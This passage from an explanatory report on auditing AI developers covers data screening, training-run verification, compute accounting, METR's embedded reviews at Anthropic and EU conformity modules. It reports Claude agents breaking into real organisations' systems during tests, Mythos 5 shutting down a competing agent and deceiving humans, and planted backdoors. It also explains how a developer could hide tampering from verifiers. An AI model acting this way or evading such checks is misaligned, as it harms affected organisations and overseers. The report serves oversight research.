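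Testing every combination of batches soon becomes impractical. A hundred batches make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a proper test of each would require a separate training run. Order can matter too, because a later batch can hide the damage from an earlier one without fully repairing it. After insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers in their standard tests by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conduct for the same purpose, but their models still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the insecure code.

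A supplier also cannot certify a batch as safe for every customer. The number lists from the teacher model that preferred owls would strongly affect a closely related model but probably have very little effect on an unrelated one. Insecure code had more effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. A certificate would have to specify which model the data was for and what that model had already learned.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data could pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. A developer therefore can't conclude that a finished model is sound because every delivery of data passed screening. Screening can still remove much bad material, and Anthropic uses it as one of several defences.

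Judging the mixture by its effect on the model makes more sense. A developer could train a copy on the planned mixture and test it before the main run, or stop at a checkpoint and test that. Examining the model's internals may reveal a fault earlier than questioning it would. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for a toxic character became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The researchers already knew which feature to watch, so an auditor looking for an unknown fault would have a harder time.

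### What a data audit can establish

Many important questions about training data concern its origin or general quality, and auditors can answer these well by sampling. If an auditor picks 300 documents at random and can trace every one to a recorded source, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 1 per cent of the collection lacks such a record. The auditor can use the same sample to check whether the developer has a licence for the material that needs one. The records may be wrong, since a website's owner may offer a licence for text that belongs to someone else, so the auditor should check some of them with the original publishers.

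Gross contamination is also easy to detect. If a supplier sends the wrong file, or someone switches off the filter for private medical records, the fault may affect several per cent of a delivery, and checking a few hundred documents is enough to find it. The auditor can also rerun the filter on the whole delivery and compare what it removes with the developer's log.

Records of origin can help even with faults that no reader would recognise. They can show that a model wrote a batch of number lists, which model it was and whether the planned student is closely related to it. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the researchers behind the owl experiment want safety checks to cover the origins of data. Tang and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. Two of their teachers had about equally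 strong preferences but passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

Good records also make rare documents easier to find. Imagine that the billion documents come from a million websites with 1,000 pages each, except for one site that supplied 250 pages, all harmful. An inspector who reads one page from every site is certain to find that site, whereas the same number of readings gave a 22 per cent chance before. If an attacker instead places one harmful page on each of 250 ordinary sites, the chance returns to 22 per cent.

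Searching for leaked test questions is easier still, because the auditor knows exactly what to look for and software can search every document. A model that has seen the questions in training may remember the answers, which inflates its score. If it would normally score 60 per cent on a test but has memorised a fifth of the answers, it will score 68 per cent. Exact searches miss translations and reworded copies, so the auditor also needs to look for close matches. Evaluators can drop or replace the affected questions before they test the finished model.

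## Re-running parts of a training run to check what the developer declared

An inspector who samples training data usually gets it from the developer, who could train on one dataset and hand over a different, clean one. The implant maker PIP did much the same when it showed its auditors records of approved gel. An outsider can test an AI developer's records, though, by repeating part of the training run. Running the same code from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, should produce very nearly the same model, so the repeat shows whether that part of the run produces the weights the developer reported.

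### From a declaration to a check

The developer keeps a training transcript: the data in order of use, the code and its settings, and the checkpoints. It must commit to this record before it knows which parts the verifier will examine, using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash and keep the file secret.

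*SciCheck* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, each with the same number of weight updates. For each segment it records the starting checkpoint, the batches of data used and the weights at the end.
2. It hashes these records, hashes the hashes together until only one is left, and publishes that one. This structure, called a Merkle tree, later lets the developer reveal one segment and prove that it belonged to the original record.
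3. The verifier picks segments using random numbers that did not exist when the developer published the hash.
4. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the verifier checks them against the published hash.
5. The verifier repeats the training in each segment and compares the resulting weights with the declared ones.

If the two sets of weights differ by more than the hardware could cause, the developer used data or code other than what it declared, or never did the computation. The verifier also has to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint is the model the developer released.

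### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer lied about 10 of them. A verifier who re-runs 100 segments at random has about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 10. If the developer lied about only one segment, the chance of picking it is 10 per cent.

| Segments re-run | Share of the original computing | Chance with 1 false | Chance with 10 false | Chance with 100 false |
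|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 260 | 26% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A dishonest developer does best to put everything it wants to hide in one place. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, repeated 1 per cent of a run's updates and caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier studies had found effective, but they had spread the tampering evenly over the run. A developer can plant a hidden fault with 250 corrupted documents. Repeating 1 per cent of updates finds at least one of these documents about 92 per cent of the time if they are in 250 different updates, but only 1 per cent of the time if they are all in the same update. An update for a large model has room for 250 documents, although the fault might not take hold as well when the model trains on them all at once.

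Even a modest chance of detection can deter a developer that has a lot to lose. A developer has an incentive to cheat only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A 10 per cent chance may be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is losing the right to sell the model, but not if it is a small fine.

### How to forge a transcript, and how to make it harder

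In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, called proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who owned a model. A thief who had copied only the final weights would have to forge a training transcript. The verifier checked that the starting weights looked random and re-ran selected segments of the training run. Later papers showed that a forger could pass without doing the original training, broadly by exploiting being free to choose the starting weights or the data.

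A developer with something to hide is harder to guard against than a thief, because it has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme that removes much of the developer's freedom to forge a transcript. The developer must hash every training example and use the result to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. To steer the weights towards a chosen target, a forger has to design examples for the exact point in training when the model will be trained on them. But altering any example changes the hash, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the data.

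Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs no retraining. A language model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier samples each declared segment of training data and checks whether the model's advantage on that sample peaks at the next checkpoint. With a 1 per cent sample, their new tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training run. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs, and others that listed more data than the model had trained on.

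This test can't find data that the developer added and did not declare, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running the affected segment did reveal additions, even when they made up only 5 per cent of the segment. The verifier can look for suspicious segments by measuring how far the weights moved in each one. A modest addition confined to a few segments would still go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect hidden faults planted with a small amount of data.

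### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Even when a developer's declaration is true, a re-run rarely matches the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1000.4 back to 1000 both times. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds that to 1001. AI chips split their sums between many parallel units, so the order can vary between chips and even between two runs on one chip. The resulting differences grow over many training updates.

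The simplest remedy is to accept small differences. Verifiers keep the segments short and measure how far honest repeats drift apart to set a tolerance. A developer can then hide a change smaller than that tolerance, and small changes to the weights can be enough to plant a hidden fault.

Other researchers try to make the results identical. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) that rounds intermediate results so that the differences don't build up. But if one chip gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns a tiny difference into a large one, so the developer also has to record which way it rounded when a value was close to the boundary. *Hawkeye* itself covers the case where an auditor wants to repeat a graphics chip's calculation on an ordinary processor.

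Developers can also force their chips to do the sums in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design published by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in June 2026, puts the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. Making the results repeatable adds much more overhead with one common way of splitting bigger models between chips.

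### Checking without seeing the secrets

A verifier who re-runs training needs the data, code and weights, which are what a developer least wants to share. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that encrypting the weights doesn't solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt them to run the check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests using a neutral group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer at first gives the verifier only hashes of the files, then later loads the files themselves onto the neutral chips, and only the verdict comes out.

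Secure hardware could serve a similar purpose on chips that one side owns. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which hides its contents from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program ran there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer's model and the auditor's questions both stay private, and the signed statement can link the score to a particular model. An auditor could then confirm that the tested version is the one on sale.

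The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Shavit also warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so he proposes that inspectors look for signs of tampering. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks rival governments should give up on finding a complex chip that both can trust. An auditor checking a private company has less reason to distrust the manufacturer, which usually has no reason to help the company cheat.

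A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs or relying on a trusted chip. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), secure hardware runs at nearly normal speed, whereas these proofs give a stronger guarantee but need much more computation. In measurements by *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights took 327 seconds on one chip. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 38 days, even for this light kind of training.

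### What it costs, and how far it has got

Re-running a tenth of a $100 million training run would cost roughly $10 million. The verifier also needs suitable hardware. A verifier with a tenth as many chips as the developer would take about as long to repeat a tenth of the run as the developer took to complete the whole run. Shavit expects developers to accept an extra cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

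Storage is a smaller problem. A copy of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would need about 810 terabytes, plus the other data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by picking segments in stages and letting the developer delete the rest. The verifier shouldn't fix the total number of picks in advance, though, because the developer could cheat without being caught once they are used up.

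Liu and Sharma ran the largest demonstration of checking a full training process with tolerable overhead. They tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, the largest of them on two chips. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about one update in a hundred. Training took up to 19 per cent longer. In the practical version, part of the checking program runs in disguised form on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption to make about a leading AI company.

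Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for much larger models. The developer would publish hashes of its intermediate calculations during training, while a device owned by the auditor recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor would then demand zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen steps. Without the device's independent record, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

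| Approach | Largest model tested | Added cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training computing, before any re-runs | That nobody finds a forgery the tests miss |
| Fingerprints and replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | A disguised program on the developer's machines |
| Hashes, network monitors and proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | None yet | Estimated 2–10% for the developer | The monitors and the mathematics |

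Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that the calculation that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights was done correctly. If that can't be done at a useful size, they would have to rethink the protocol. They cite an earlier estimate that existing proof methods cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, so their own figure of 2 to 10 per cent needs to be demonstrated. No developer appears to have published a trial of any of these methods on a production-scale model.

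Reinforcement learning is a serious gap in these methods. Much of the data in such a run consists of the model's own answers, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand, and the scheme of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work. Yet Google's misplaced penalty and Anthropic's broken exercises both arose there. A developer could at least publish hashes of the exercises and scoring rules before the run starts, which would stop it from substituting better ones afterwards.

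Verifiers can also check a model's use after training by re-running a sample of customers' requests with the declared weights and settings and comparing the answers with the originals. Cankaya's design does this for whole data centres. A check like this could have caught the fault that put stray Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's answers in 2025, because a server working correctly would have produced different text.

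### What a matching run proves

If the re-run segments match, the verifier has good evidence that the released weights came from the declared data, code and amount of compute. This makes other audits more reliable, because a data inspector can be fairly sure of sampling the real training set, and an investigator looking for a hidden aim can trust the training files.

A matching re-run does not show that the model is safe, because the check only compares a run with its description, like a review of the MCAS code against its specification. If Google had declared the reward settings that penalised its model for writing about shortcuts, a verifier could have repeated the run perfectly, and the model would again have learned not to mention them. The lists of numbers that passed on a fondness for owls would also match what the developer declared.

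The transcript also doesn't establish where the data came from. If an undeclared model wrote some of the training examples, the hashes would match even though the examples might carry that model's traits.

A matching run also doesn't rule out other runs. Shavit says that publishing transcripts would not prove that a company hadn't also trained models in secret. This is the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, and re-running more segments of the declared run does not solve it.

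### Accounting for all the computing

The proposed answer is to count the chips and determine what each one was doing. This is like checking PIP's gel purchases against its implant sales. Few factories can make the specialised chips that large training runs need, so a register of who owns these chips is at least conceivable.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner must produce a training transcript that explains every hash. If a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a year on a secret run, inspectors who examine 60 chips have a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one used in the run. Shavit's own calculation, which allows for gaps in the chips' records, also gives about 60 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020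 model, would need only about ten modern chips for a year, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections.

Existing chips mostly don't keep such records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this kind of logging is one to five years away. Chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from training.

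Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that each company keep a database of all its computing in chip-hours, with an entry for each job and its purpose. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to measure how much computing goes into making models more capable, but it isn't accurate enough to rule out a secret run. If the whole error were unexplained computing, a company with 100,000 chips could have 6,000 unaccounted for, more than the secret run in the example needs.

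An auditor could also try to verify that a data centre is not training a leading model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for compartmentalization, a property that serving customers naturally has but such training necessarily lacks. This check would not expose the company's work. But neither this method nor a database covers chips that the auditor doesn't know about, including any that the company rents under another name.

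All these methods are meant to find large runs, but fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it misbehave. A job that small would go unnoticed in any big company's accounts. An auditor can use the transcript to detect extra training in a released model, because the training changes the weights and their hash no longer matches the final one in the transcript. If only the company's own staff use the model, the auditor first has to learn that it exists.

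## METR at Anthropic: outside evaluators working inside a company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR desks, company computers and nearly the same access as its own staff. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI models. Someone who works inside a company is much more likely than an outsider to know which models it has. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for a year, with access that varied from one review to the next, so its published work gives some idea of what extra access reveals.

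### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including three METR staff, had proposed a design for such audits. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can cover | Feasible in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
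| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out serious deception | The same range | No |

Suppose a developer says it monitors everything its staff do with an unreleased model. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the developer's description of the monitoring and ask about it. At the second level, the auditor might also read alerts and interview the people who respond to them. At the highest level, the auditor would have to establish that no part of the company was using the model outside the monitored system.

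The design also combines periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for fast-changing products. Each conclusion lapses when one of its assumptions fails. For example, a finding that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage would not apply to a stronger model.

### Reviewing what the company wrote

METR's first review at Anthropic was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Much of the argument relied on the models' limited abilities. Opus 4 often failed at complex work that took more than tens of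 minutes, and Anthropic thought it couldn't reliably hide evidence of its actions.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and samples from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and followed up in writing and in calls. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle. It also asked what had happened to a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early snapshots of the model, which an evaluator with only the finished model would have had no reason to ask about.

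The questions also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read.

METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It also didn't expect its methods to work against a developer that tried to game the review. Nearly all the private evidence came from Anthropic, so the exercise falls towards the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' scale.

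Later reviews were more critical of Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 both before and after Anthropic revised it. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, its wording and the well-known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

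According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff also tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring directly, attacking it for three weeks and finding several new vulnerabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, METR assessed each company instead of a particular model. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed this assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing anything.

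### The October agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to going further by giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both completed models and training pipelines, where faults like Google's misplaced penalty arise.

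Amodei had also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

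Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. As Reuters describes them, there are three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, for chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
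| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second | METR |

The METR team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire*, a French news article, reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

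The exception for architecture could matter because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators who couldn't see the design would need someone at Anthropic to tell them about the change.

Preparing evidence for METR had already revealed a gap in Anthropic's own search for security incidents. In July, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts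 and found nothing else as serious. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, METR will investigate all four incidents independently.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic raised its rating of the danger posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade-press report. The risk report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

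METR's response came out five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but METR had started work under the old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

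METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. A reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, even if everything in it was true. In the 2025 review, by contrast, METR had judged that the few redactions relevant to its assessment were appropriate.

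Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on the models' limits, so their conclusion may not hold for long. The next model will probably not have the same weaknesses, whereas better safeguards might protect against it too.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development, in a study that was separate from the agreement on embedded evaluators and began before it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data on training, computing and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

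The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and has some of the weaknesses METR had criticised in May, so the benchmark trend is better evidence.

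The trend depended on models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic had finished training three since the summer, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. That argument no longer works when the internal models are included. Even accurate evaluations of each model at release could have missed the acceleration.

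The public can't check much of this. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's report in German, including its statement that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than they ideally should.

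Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. If he is right, a second evaluator with the same access would be a better remedy than full publication, because it could check METR's reasoning without revealing those details to competitors.

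METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it did not trigger the threshold for automated research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not say this with confidence, given METR's estimate. Anthropic had some room to disagree, because the released model was a variant of Model 3 and METR had tested an early version that was somewhat better at AI research. But Anthropic did not need METR's consent to release the model, because METR has many witness points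 but no hold points, in the terms of the Vogtle inspection plans.

### Can six people audit Anthropic?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people with an employee's access also get as many documents to read as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve. John Strand, of another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

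The number is more reasonable than it sounds, since the NRC's inspections at Vogtle took the equivalent of about seven full-time people. However, the NRC had a list of acceptance criteria, and the concrete it inspected didn't change after setting. METR has to decide what to look for at a company that finished training three models within a few months.

At one minute per transcript, the six could together read 720,000 in a year of full-time work. They could read the 141,000 in Anthropic's first search in about ten weeks, but the 481 million in the second would take them nearly 670 years. If they read a random 720,000 of those, they would have a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the four known incidents.

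Evaluators therefore need to use software for most of the reading, as Anthropic did. The first stage of Anthropic's search looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. An evaluator who relied on this search would be trusting one Claude model's review of others. The evaluator could test the search with little effort by adding some transcripts of known break-ins and counting how many it finds.

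### Who chooses them and who pays them

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that METR has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it.

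Working together daily may strengthen such ties, and familiarity seemed to make inspections of medical-device plants less informative. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. Rotating the six METR staff would also help.

Evaluators may also soften their findings to keep their access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

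METR's record is some evidence against this fear. It publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and received much better access in October. But Anthropic had just called on the whole industry to admit evaluators, so excluding a critic would have been embarrassing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether METR left out or toned down any criticism.

METR takes no payment from the companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists private donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies among METR's funders. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It could therefore manage financially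 without Anthropic as a partner, but it could no longer do this kind of work there.

By contrast, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its chosen evaluators. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has written an open letter opposing such commercial ties. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid from a central fund reported more pollution. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for AI evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She compares the present system to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

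Independence wouldn't solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring that risk. METR's reviews mostly weigh arguments, so another competent group might reach a different conclusion from the same files.

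### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns a lot from talking with its staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

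The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

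Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The public evidence doesn't establish what happened. Either way, other employees may become more cautious unless they know exactly what they may tell an outsider. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

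OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will send a team of six for four months. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for undermining their developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
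- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to a staged audit, and Apollo will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

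### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends its arrangement by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

METR's access was similar to that of resident bank examiners in the United States, but METR lacked their authority. Bank examiners work for government agencies. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and it must show them its records. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it or can restrict the bank's business. National banks pay for their examiners through compulsory fees to their regulator, but the regulator hires them. Anthropic selected METR, decided which records to withhold and could end the arrangement, although doing so would attract attention.

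METR's assessment was public, which gives it an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Anyone could read in November that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, and compare that with the company's decision a few days later. Such publicity can embarrass a developer into acting, but only a binding contract or a law could require the developer to wait for an evaluator's consent.

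## The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act: when the law requires an audit

In a few cases, European Union law will require AI developers to get an outside body's consent before they sell a system, starting no earlier than December 2027. Most other rules and proposals let developers proceed without consent but require evidence at release, at fixed intervals or after something has changed. The timing of these checks largely determines which faults an auditor could find while there is still time to act.

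### Europe's menu of inspections

Decision 768/2008/EC is a menu of 16 procedures, called modules, for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. EU lawmakers choose from it for each kind of product. For gas cookers made in series, they chose type approval followed by one of four checks on production. The AI Act of 2024 uses very little of the menu in its own procedures:

| Modules | What gets checked | Used in the AI Act's own procedures? |
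|---|---|---|
| A, C | The maker checks its own work | Yes, for most high-risk uses |
| A1, A2, C1, C2 | As above, plus supervised tests or random checks of products | No |
| B | The design and a specimen | No |
| D, D1, E, E1 | The quality system for production or final inspection | No |
| F, F1 | Every product, or a sample from each batch | No |
| G | One individual product | No |
| H, H1 | The quality system for design, production and testing; in H1 also the design | Something close to H1, for some biometric systems |

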